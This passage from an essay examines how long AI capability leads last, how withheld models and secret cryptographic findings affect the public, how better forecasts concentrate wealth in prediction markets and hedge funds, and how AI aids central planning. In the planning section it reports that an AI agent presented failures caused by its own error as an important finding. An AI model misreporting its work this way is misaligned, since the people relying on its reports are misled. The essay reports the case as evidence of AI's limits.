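3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order forbids using it to create a compulsory licence.

It soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the government apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal test behind it.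 On 26 June, OpenAI agreed to a government request to launch GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and told the government who they were. On 8 July, news came that the government had cleared a broad launch.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the law site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August, but the administration has refused to publish it. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. His earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject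 the Democratic National Committee.

That example is hypothetical, and the Center for American Progress is a left-leaning opponent of the administration. Conner also concedes that the government may have had a legitimate reason to act against Mythos. But other critics reached the same view of the system, including FAI, a think tank nearer the right, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security, another law site, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit that Congress had not authorised. But a company might never bring such a case. A Lawfare contributor observed in September that "voluntary" looks different to a company whose customer is the federal government.

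Early access would improve the government's own understanding most if officials could use the models for analysis as well as security tests. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model it receives, but those limits are not public. Officials might be allowed to ask an unreleased model how to win a trade negotiation, or only to test whether it can hack into a power station.

Companies also restrict access voluntarily. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model in September, it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

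These delays add up. Suppose a company uses a model internally for two months, then shares it with the government, shares it with partners 30 days later, and sells it to everyone 30 days after that. If an open-weight model matches it 93 days after the public release (the only delay here that comes from a measurement), people who rely on open-weight models get that ability about seven months after the company's staff and five months after the government.

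People abroad may have to rely on open-weight models more than Americans do, because a US export control can cut off their access to closed models overnight. The US government has not restricted open models so far. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover them, and Mozilla notes that the government debated banning them and decided against it.

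### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A company can also choose whom to tell about a discovery while keeping the model that made it. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

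On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, the companies confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. They also withheld the exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long the companies and the government had known.

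There is a strong safety case for this secrecy. Replacing cryptography takes a long time, and anyone who learned the method now could attack systems that still use the old cryptography. The companies had expected to take several years to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They announced the danger and the remedy but not the method, so other organisations can protect themselves without understanding the flaw.

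Those organisations still had to decide how urgently to act, and the official notices were little help. The joint notice of 2 December reported no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but some way off. Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and officials coordinated their statements.

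The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures, so bitcoin owners could not tell. The price rose by about 3% on 5 December and fell back by mid-afternoon. Someone who knew the algorithm could have traded on that knowledge, though there is no sign that anyone did. The US government also now knows of flaws in systems that other governments and its own citizens may still be using. The public does not know whether it can exploit those flaws.

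Outside experts could check some claims of this kind without learning all the details. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about earlier findings, explains that a complete break is easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company could also keep the code secret and recover a key chosen by an outsider, although this would reveal which algorithm it had broken. If the discovery only makes an attack somewhat faster, experts usually have to study the mathematics.

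Those earlier findings show what Anthropic has been willing to publish. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing harmless discoveries and withholding dangerous ones is sensible, but it keeps the most consequential results out of the public record, so people who judge AI by that record will tend to underestimate it.

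### What wears a lead away

This kind of secrecy may not last, because two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. They may not have found the same ones, but a third laboratory could well find either set. The companies warn that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

Competition also shortens leads, since a rival usually matches the leading model within months. But this helps the public only if somebody releases the new model. If Anthropic and OpenAI both decide that their strongest models are too dangerous to sell, they can stay close to each other in capability while their lead over everyone else grows.

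Information about internal models can also leak. The public knows about the dispute over them largely because employees talked to Axios. A thief who copied a model's parameters would spread its abilities much further, and Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its parameters. Better security protects people from anyone who might steal the model, and it also makes the company's lead last longer.

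Withholding models could also slow the open-weight developers, because some developers train on a stronger model's answers. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies are already falling behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made this copying harder. The commenter gives no figures, and Raschka's three-month estimate doesn't suggest that the open-weight lag has grown.

### When a lead of a few months matters

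Mythos is an example of how long an exclusive AI ability lasts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was exceptionally good at hacking and restricted access to it. By June, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that open-weight models had come close enough to make the restriction pointless. That was probably premature, since AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag implies that an open-weight model would have matched Mythos between August and November. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A lead of a few months is useful in cybersecurity because defenders can find and fix many flaws in that time.

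The same lead seems to matter less in forecasting. On Metaculus, the combined forecasts of the best bots scored −20 against human professionals in spring 2025 and −1.25 a year later. If the improvement was steady, three months of progress added about 4.7 points, so a forecaster with a three-month lead would have given roughly 5% more probability to what happened, such as 63% instead of 60%. This is a rough estimate, since the questions changed and the bots had been falling further behind before spring 2025. An advantage that small would rarely decide a single political contest, though it could matter to someone making thousands of bets.

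A lead in AI also matters more when the other side has less time to respond. Suppose a government has AI that its opponents can match after three months. If it uses that AI to draft a pension reform that takes two years to pass, its opponents would have 21 months to look for flaws with equally good AI. But if the government plans a surprise decree that takes effect in a week, they would catch up long after the decree was in force.

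Faster AI progress makes a lead of any given length more valuable. Mozilla's figures for task length give a way to calculate this. They concern tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months lets the leader's model handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L* / *D*)

The length of the tasks closed models can complete has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead over open-weight models means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. When open-weight models can complete a seven-hour task, closed models can complete one that takes about 12 hours.

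| Time for task length to double | Value of a 4.4-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months (recent pace) | 1.7 times longer tasks |
| 2 months | 4.6 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |

The last two rows are hypothetical and assume that the lag stays the same in months, which it might not. Mozilla finds that open-weight models have been improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But a company that uses its best internal model to build the next one could extend its lead.

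A model that can work 21 times longer would have a greater advantage in work that takes a long time, such as reading a rival's entire public record or testing a plan against hundreds of possible responses, than in forecasting elections. Its election forecasts wouldn't be 21 times better, because much of what decides an election is uncertain whatever anyone does. Courts and legislatures would have particular trouble keeping up. At the recent pace, AI would be able to handle tasks about four and a half times as long by the end of a year-long parliamentary inquiry as it could at the start. If the length doubled every month, the tasks would be about 4,000 times as long.

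## How better forecasts turn into concentrated wealth

A good forecast makes money only when someone acts on it. The simplest way is to bet against people who disagree, as traders do when they buy something they think is underpriced. In 1956, a researcher at Bell Labs worked out how fast a better forecaster's money can grow.

### What accuracy is worth to a gambler

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly imagines a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the bookmakers hear them. If the wire is always right, he should bet all his money on each game, which doubles it every time at even odds. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything will eventually ruin him, and he does better to bet a fixed share of his current money on each game.

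Kelly calculated which share makes the money grow fastest in the long run. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should divide all his money among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely he thinks each one is, whatever the odds. Someone who gives a candidate a 60% chance puts 60% of her money on the candidate and 40% against. At even odds, the 40% against cancels an equal amount bet on the candidate, so in effect she bets only the remaining 20%.

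Her money grows at a rate that depends on two errors, the market's and her own. The right measure of error here is relative entropy. For a yes-or-no event with true probability *p* and a forecast *r*, it is

*D*(*p*, *r*) = *p* ln(*p* / *r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*))

This is zero when the forecast is exactly right and rises as the forecast moves away from the truth. Now suppose the market's probability is *m* and the bettor's is *b*. If the event happens, her money is multiplied by *b*/*m*, because she put a share *b* on it and each dollar pays 1/*m*. If it doesn't happen, her money is multiplied by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *m*). The average change in the logarithm of her wealth is therefore

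*p* ln(*b* / *m*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *b*) / (1 − *m*)) = *D*(*p*, *m*) − *D*(*p*, *b*)

This is the market's error minus her own. The table applies it to events with a true probability of 0.60 that the market puts at 0.50. Typical wealth is what a bettor has if exactly 60 of 100 events happen.

| Forecast | Share of money at risk | Growth per bet (log) | Typical wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
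| 0.50 | 0% | 0 | 1.0 times the start |
| 0.55 | 10% | 0.0150 | 4.5 times |
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.0201 | 7.5 times |
| 0.70 | 40% | −0.0024 | 0.8 times |

The forecaster who says 0.70 picks the favorable side of every bet but still loses money, because she is overconfident and stakes too much.

Forecasting 0.60 instead of 0.50 improves the expected Brier score in this example by only 0.01. Gains this small would still be possible if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the limits of forecasting, but this one multiplies a typical bettor's money by 7.5 over 100 bets. A limit on accuracy therefore doesn't rule out large profits if the market is slightly wrong and the bettor can bet often. The forecaster who says 0.60 typically has 1.7 times as much money as the one who says 0.55 after 100 bets, and 163 times as much after 1,000.

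The perfect forecaster's results depend heavily on luck. If only 55 of the 100 events happen, she ends up with about as much money as she started with, and if 65 happen, she has 57 times her starting money.

The result also depends on being able to reinvest. Kelly notes that a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week, and not reinvest his winnings, should follow a different rule. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online explainer, gives an example with the same 60% chance at even odds. Someone who starts with $100 and makes 300 bets of $1 can expect to gain $60, while someone who follows Kelly's rule for the same number of bets would typically end up with about $42,000.

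### When accurate traders come to own the market

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a real market traders win money from each other, and prices change as money moves between them. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied which traders still have money in the long run, starting with a "complete" market, where people can trade on every outcome that affects them. In such a market, a trader's survival depends on how accurate their beliefs are and how much they value future spending compared with spending now. If everyone is equally patient, traders who learn the truth keep a share of the wealth, while the share held by those who stay wrong shrinks towards zero.

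To see how long this could take, suppose everyone bets by Kelly's rule on events with a true probability of 0.60. One trader knows the probability and starts with 1% of the money. If everybody else always says 0.50, she owns half the money after about 230 bets. If they say 0.55, she needs about 900. As she gets richer, her bets move the price closer to her forecast, which makes her forecasts worth less to her. In the first case, the price has risen to 0.55 by the time she owns half the money.

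A trader can make up for less accurate forecasts by spending less. If the trader who forecasts a probability of 0.60 spends half a percent of her wealth between bets, a trader who forecasts 0.55 and spends nothing will keep up with her.

Blume and Easley also show that the result can fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. For example, a translator who expects AI to take her job can't easily sell a share of her future wages. In such markets, traders' goals and attitudes to risk can matter as well as their accuracy, so accurate traders may not win out. New money also keeps entering real markets from people who have not yet lost any. The theorem therefore describes a tendency that other forces can slow or reverse.

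If the most accurate trader did end up with all the money, the public could lose too. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that such a market loses the benefit of different people's errors cancelling out. Restrictions on trading may therefore have some value. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) argues that limits on borrowing or higher trading costs can leave society better off when people hold different beliefs.

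In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why informed traders must keep earning a return on their research. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, nobody would recover the cost of doing it. People would stop, prices would become less accurate, and research would become profitable again. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover what they spend on research.

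This argument also implies a limit on profits, because if research pays much more than it costs, more people will do it. AI that makes the same analysis cheaper for everyone should therefore reduce what anyone can earn from it. Traders can expect lasting profits only if they have something rivals can't buy, such as private data or a model nobody else can use.

### Who makes money on prediction markets

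Prediction markets are a good place to test these ideas because Polymarket's trades are public. The markets have also grown large, with people trading nearly $24 billion a month on Polymarket and Kalshi by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026).

Most of the profits on the prediction market Polymarket go to very few people. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that, among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Profits were even more concentrated in bets on the 2026 US midterm elections, where the top 1% of accounts took 91%, or about $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

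These figures don't prove that the winners are better forecasters. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the top 1% of Polymarket accounts also put up 79.2% of the money. If profits were proportional to the amount bet, they would be about as concentrated as Akey and colleagues found.

Researchers at London Business School and Yale tried to separate skill from luck in $13.76 billion of Polymarket trades from 2023 to 2025. They kept each account's choice of events, stakes and timing but randomized whether it bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times and called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the random versions (described in Nechepurenko 2026, *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*).

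About 3% of Polymarket accounts passed a test meant to distinguish skill from luck. Together with a small group of market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, they took a little over 30% of all gains. Nearly all the remaining gains went to people who had made money but whose results could have been luck. Among the most profitable accounts, only 12% passed the test, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*.

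Some of these "lucky" winners may still have been skilled. The perfect forecaster in the Kelly example has about an 18% chance of winning no more than 55 of her 100 bets, so a test like this one could easily miss her. The accounts that passed seem to have a real advantage, since 44% of them also passed on a separate set of events, compared with about 10% in similar studies of mutual fund managers. Akey and colleagues are more doubtful. They found that traders who did well one month were only modestly more likely to do well the next, and that even this modest effect might be due to which traders remained in the sample.

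Much of the skill also seems to lie in how people trade rather than in foresight. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the Akey study's four researchers said the top traders act as market makers and react fastest to news. But the traders who lose the most do the same, so this doesn't guarantee a profit. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) examined markets where people bet on whether something will happen by each of several dates. It estimates that 1.4–3.8% of the accounts it tested had real skill at predicting when events would happen, and almost none had any at predicting whether they would.

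Some winners know things they could not have worked out from public information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets on military events win 52% of the time, although bets priced as unlikely to pay off should win much less often. Nechepurenko notes that the skill test can't distinguish a trader with a good model from one with a secret. However, Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the very largest winners.

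The evidence on automated traders is mostly indirect. Bloomberg found that most profits on Polymarket since the start of 2025 had gone to a small group of high-volume traders who were probably using software, while everyone else had lost a combined $131 million (Chepkova, 2026, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*). But trading a lot isn't enough to make money. In a six-week sample that Pew Research Center studied, 33% of users with at least 1,000 trades lost more than $1,000, and 27% gained that much.

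Margins can be thin even for the winners. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses Kalshi's own records of trading on the 2024 US elections. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users and 79% of the volume, and earned a 1.5% return. People who made a single trade lost 56% of their money, largely because most of them bet on Kamala Harris. One election is weak evidence of anyone's skill, but the difference in volume means that a tiny group set most of the prices.

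Kalshi doesn't publish detailed results for individual users, so outsiders have to estimate who loses. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that people who accepted other traders' offers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, about 1.8% of the $32 billion traded. It treats all of them as ordinary users, though professionals also accept offers. While the institute was working on the estimate, Kalshi's data partner closed public access to the detailed figures. It later offered them to customers who pay $40,000, which a trading firm can afford more easily than a journalist can. The partner denies that critical news coverage prompted the change.

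Informed traders can also help everyone else, because anyone can read the prices they set. In the month before the 2024 election, market-based forecasts of the national race had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while the leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, writes that the skilled 3% are responsible for most of the accuracy of prices and that other people's losses pay for it. Such a market narrows the gap in understanding while widening the gap in wealth. But *Whether Is Not When* found that accounts skilled at timing made money without adding any information to current prices.

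### Hedge funds that use AI

Financial markets are far bigger than prediction markets, so a small advantage there can earn much more. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people. Funds rarely say how they use AI, so the researchers inferred it. They had ChatGPT analyse companies' conference calls with investors, then checked how well its conclusions explained the parts of each fund's trading that ordinary financial data could not. By this measure, 21% of hedge fund companies used generative AI in 2022 and nearly 60% did in 2024.

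Investment companies that relied heavily on generative AI earned about 2–4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than those that relied on it little. The advantage appeared after ChatGPT's release, which makes it less likely that these companies had simply always been better. Their individual trades also suggest that AI helped. Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's analysis returned 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that disagreed.

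ChatGPT was available to everyone, but only some investors gained from it. Large, older and more active hedge fund companies earned significantly more, while small, young and passive ones did not, nor did other investment companies. Companies that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release gained the most. Sheng and colleagues conclude that a public tool can still widen the differences between investors, because using it well takes data and expertise. But they did not measure each company's private data, so the larger companies may have gained for other reasons, such as better staff or lower trading costs.

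An earlier kind of AI also gave hedge funds an advantage, but the advantage didn't last. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises work by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu on funds that use AI to predict prices and choose trades. Before 2017, these funds beat others by about 0.5 percentage points a month. After that, their advantage was too small to distinguish from zero, even for funds that had adopted AI early. This is roughly what one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument once rivals learn the same methods.

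The two studies are compatible. Sheng and colleagues looked at the first two or three years of a new technology, when an advantage is most likely, and the advantage they found may also fade. But a fund keeps what it earned in the meantime. An extra 3% a year for five years leaves it about 16% bigger than it would otherwise be, and it can spend the extra money on data and staff for the next technology.

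So far, AI-driven funds are too small to dominate finance. Those in Chen, Sialm and Xu's data held about $12 billion in 2024, a little over 1% of US hedge fund assets. That total includes only funds that describe their strategies as using AI, not the many others whose managers use ChatGPT for research.

### Data and the size of firms

Most companies use forecasts to run their business rather than to trade. A supermarket that predicts a fall in demand can order less food and avoid being left with stock it can't sell. Better forecasts can benefit everyone in this case because less food is wasted. In a prediction market, by contrast, every dollar one trader wins comes from another trader.

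Better forecasts may help large companies most. If they save 1% of costs, a shop that spends $500,000 a year saves $5,000, and a chain that spends $5 billion saves $50 million. Only the chain saves enough to justify a team of analysts. Both can now afford forecasts at $8 each, but someone still has to connect them to the firm's sales records and act on the results.

Large companies also benefit from the data they produce, in a theory set out in Juliane Begenau, Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp's *Big Data in Finance and the Growth of Large Firms* (2018). Big, old companies do more business and have a longer history, so they leave more data for investors to analyse. As computers get better at processing this data, investors become more certain about those companies than about small ones. Investors then accept a lower return for financing the big companies, which can therefore raise money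 more cheaply and grow even bigger. In this theory, a company can benefit without analysing any data itself, because investors do the analysis.

The theory predates ChatGPT, and it describes how data might affect firms, which is weaker evidence than measuring how data did affect them. AI could also help small companies in the same way. A bank that could never afford to have a person study a bakery's accounts can have an AI do it for a few dollars, and may then lend to the bakery on better terms.

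The value of extra data also falls as a company collects more. Suppose a retailer wants to know what share of its customers will buy a new product, and the true figure is about half. An estimate from a sample of 100 customers is typically off by five percentage points. With 10,000 customers the error falls to half a point, and with a million to a twentieth of a point. The first hundredfold increase removes nearly all the error, so the second hardly matters for this question. Extra data matters more to a company that wants to predict what each type of customer in each town will buy, because it has to divide its million customers into thousands of small groups.

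Better forecasting is only one way AI could concentrate wealth, and others may have a larger effect. A company could earn much more by selling AI or using it to replace workers. That wealth could still widen the gap in understanding, as Hadshar warns, because its owners could buy better analysis.

### Why the gains don't grow forever

People who sell AI forecasting make the most dramatic claims about it. One founder told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but these are anecdotes, and founders whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

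The first claim is at least arithmetically possible. A bettor with the same advantage as the perfect forecaster in the Kelly example would typically turn $35 into $2 million after about 540 bets, and an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. But growing at the same rate for another seven months would produce more than $100 billion, which is more than Kalshi's users could lose. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest.

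A large bet also changes the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, it trades at 50 cents, and each $1,000 of buying raises the price by a cent. A trader who knows the true chance is 60% can keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents. By then she has spent $10,000, at an average of about 55 cents per contract, and can expect a profit of roughly $900. She would make no more if she had $10 million. Many political markets are this small or smaller. *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) found that 87% of the markets it examined on 2026 congressional races held less than $10,000.

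Small markets favour small traders in one respect, because a hobbyist can use all her money there and a billionaire can't. Without such limits, people with the same skill would all grow richer at the same rate. In the Kelly example, a person who starts with $1,000 and one who starts with $1 million would each have about 7.5 times as much after 100 bets, so the second would still be a thousand times richer. The rich pull further ahead in relative terms only if they have better forecasts or more chances to use them. The hedge fund results suggest that large investors had such an advantage in the first years of generative AI, despite the cost of moving prices.

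Some markets also limit how much people can bet, which caps what informed traders can win but can make prices less useful to everyone else. PredictIt, a US political betting site, allowed each trader only $850 per contract in 2016, so no one could grow rich there. According to Crane and Strumpf, the limit also stopped well-informed traders from setting the price, and traders' positions followed their party loyalties more closely than on Kalshi.

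Competition limits profits most when rivals have the same tools. If two traders' AIs both give an event a 60% chance, the traders have no reason to bet against each other, and their trades quickly push the price of a $1 contract on that event to 60 cents. Their profits then come from people who trade without good forecasts, and those profits shrink if these people leave or start using AI too. A fund with an exclusive model could keep profiting until its rivals caught up.

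### From wealth to political influence

Getting very rich from forecasting gives someone power over other people only in a limited sense. To influence a government, they have to spend the money on something that changes its decisions, such as campaigns, lobbying or a newspaper, and researchers disagree about how well this works.

The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed US policy changes with what people at different incomes wanted. Policy followed the preferences of affluent people and organised interest groups, while the preferences of average citizens had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies, so one group could rarely win at the other's expense. The study also defined "affluent" as about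 the 90th percentile of income. People at that level are far less rich than a successful hedge fund manager, who may have more influence or use it differently.

Nobody seems to have traced money from AI-assisted forecasts into politics. Profits from political betting are too small to matter much nationally. The top 1% of Polymarket accounts made $23 million on the midterms, in a country that spends billions on its elections. Hedge fund profits are large enough to matter, but rich people often support opposing sides, and extra money for both may change little.

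The link between wealth and political power is likely to be strongest where a modest sum buys a lot of influence and few people are paying attention, such as in a local election or a decision about an obscure exchange rule. Wealthy traders also have a direct interest in exchange rules, because changes to who may trade or what data exchanges must publish can protect the source of their profits.

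## Whether AI lets leaders plan better and control more from the centre

A trader can profit just from knowing what will happen, but a minister or chief executive also has to decide how to respond and get thousands of people to carry out the decision. AI could help with both tasks by improving the leader's plans and by showing the leader what is happening in distant offices and towns, so that fewer decisions depend on the judgement of people there.

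### From information to a plan

Suppose a ministry wants to raise the toll on a busy bridge. It gathers information, such as traffic counts and haulage companies' accounts, and works out what the likely opponents want. It then draws up several versions of the toll, considers how people would respond to each, and picks one. Once the new toll is in force, the ministry watches for signs of mistakes.

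| Step | What AI adds | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Reads every public document on the subject | Misses secrets and things nobody wrote down |
| Model rivals | Suggests each opponent's aims and likely moves | Makes different opponents behave alike |
| Generate options | Produces hundreds cheaply | Many of them are similar |
| Simulate responses | Plays out a plan many times | Produces believable stories that nobody can check |
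| Choose | Ranks options quickly | Often disagrees with experts |
| Monitor | Reads new results every day | Can mistake its own errors for findings |

AI is already useful for gathering public information. Forethought describes a system that could take any news story and suggest the motives of the people in it, using company filings, past statements and similar records. Investigative journalists do this now, but slowly and at great expense. However, public records often lack the most important facts, because people take the most care to hide them.

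Modelling rivals is harder. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models play it. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed on particular actions. They also hardly changed when the researchers told the models to play pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so such a simulation would be little help in predicting an unusual opponent.

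Newer models reason about opponents in more detail. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three of them play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and considered what the other side believed. But none gave way, and nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. Real governments have backed down in such crises. A president who used these models to predict an opponent's response might wrongly expect the opponent to fight when it was ready to settle.

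Forethought's sketch of automated scenario planning works much like a wargame. Language models play the people involved, and another model acts as "game master" and determines the effects of their actions. The system repeats this hundreds of times and looks for patterns. Repetition shows how far the outcome depends on chance, but every run shares the game master's mistakes, such as overestimating how much voters care about bridge tolls. Testers can try the system on past events, but they can't check a scenario about 2030 before then.

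AI makes it easy to produce options, but they can be unimaginative. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, describes a study in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that don't reason before answering kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models covered a wider range, but no model suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely. An AI adviser with the same weakness would rarely tell a minister that a policy will make no difference.

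AI also struggles to come up with ideas as good as the best human ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to match a training technique that human researchers had recently invented. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

AI models can be much better at choosing between options that people have already produced. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model put nearly four out of five pairs of projects in the right order. Its ranking correlated at 0.74 with the results, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for experienced managers and trained investors. Combining human and AI judgements did no better than the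 best model alone. Thirty projects is a small sample, though, and people running crowdfunding projects don't change their behaviour to defeat whoever is assessing them. In science, Evans found that AI evaluators agreed only weakly with experts.

Monitoring a plan requires someone to notice when a result is wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI do tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A ministry's AI could similarly report that drivers had stopped using a bridge when the traffic counter was broken.

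In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met about 82% of the criteria on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The models tended to stop at their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

One reason for such results may be that errors accumulate. If a plan has six steps and AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all six right only 53% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 74%. These figures assume that errors are independent and uncorrected, but they show how a small advantage at each step can become a large one over a whole plan. They also show why a skilled person who checks the work can add so much.

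### Who gains from AI advice

Early experiments in business strategy suggested that AI would help weaker planners most. For *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim took ten plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up programme, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5, an early model, each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. Then 250 people with investment experience rated the plans without knowing which ones AI had written.

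The AI plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. The gain was 0.29 over the rejected plans and about zero over the accepted ones, so AI brought the weak plans closer to the strong ones. But nobody started the businesses, so the evaluators could judge only how promising a plan looked.

In a second study, Csaszar and colleagues had AI score 138 plans from a business school competition. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the average scores of the investors who judged the contest. The AI agreed with the investors' average more than individual investors agreed with each other. This makes AI a reasonable substitute for a panel for sorting through hundreds of plans, though it could also reproduce the panel's mistakes.

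An experiment with real businesses had a different result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and gave a random selection of them an AI business assistant based on GPT-4. Over five months, the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. However, the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

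If a struggling shop made $100 a month and a successful one made $200, changes of that size would leave them making about $90 and $230, and the gap between them would grow from $100 to about $140.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) explains that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out. A newer model would probably give fewer bad suggestions, so the harm may have shrunk. But if the pattern holds in politics, a government with experienced officials would gain more from the same AI than a small campaign group, and a powerful leader with poor judgement could be worse off for using it.

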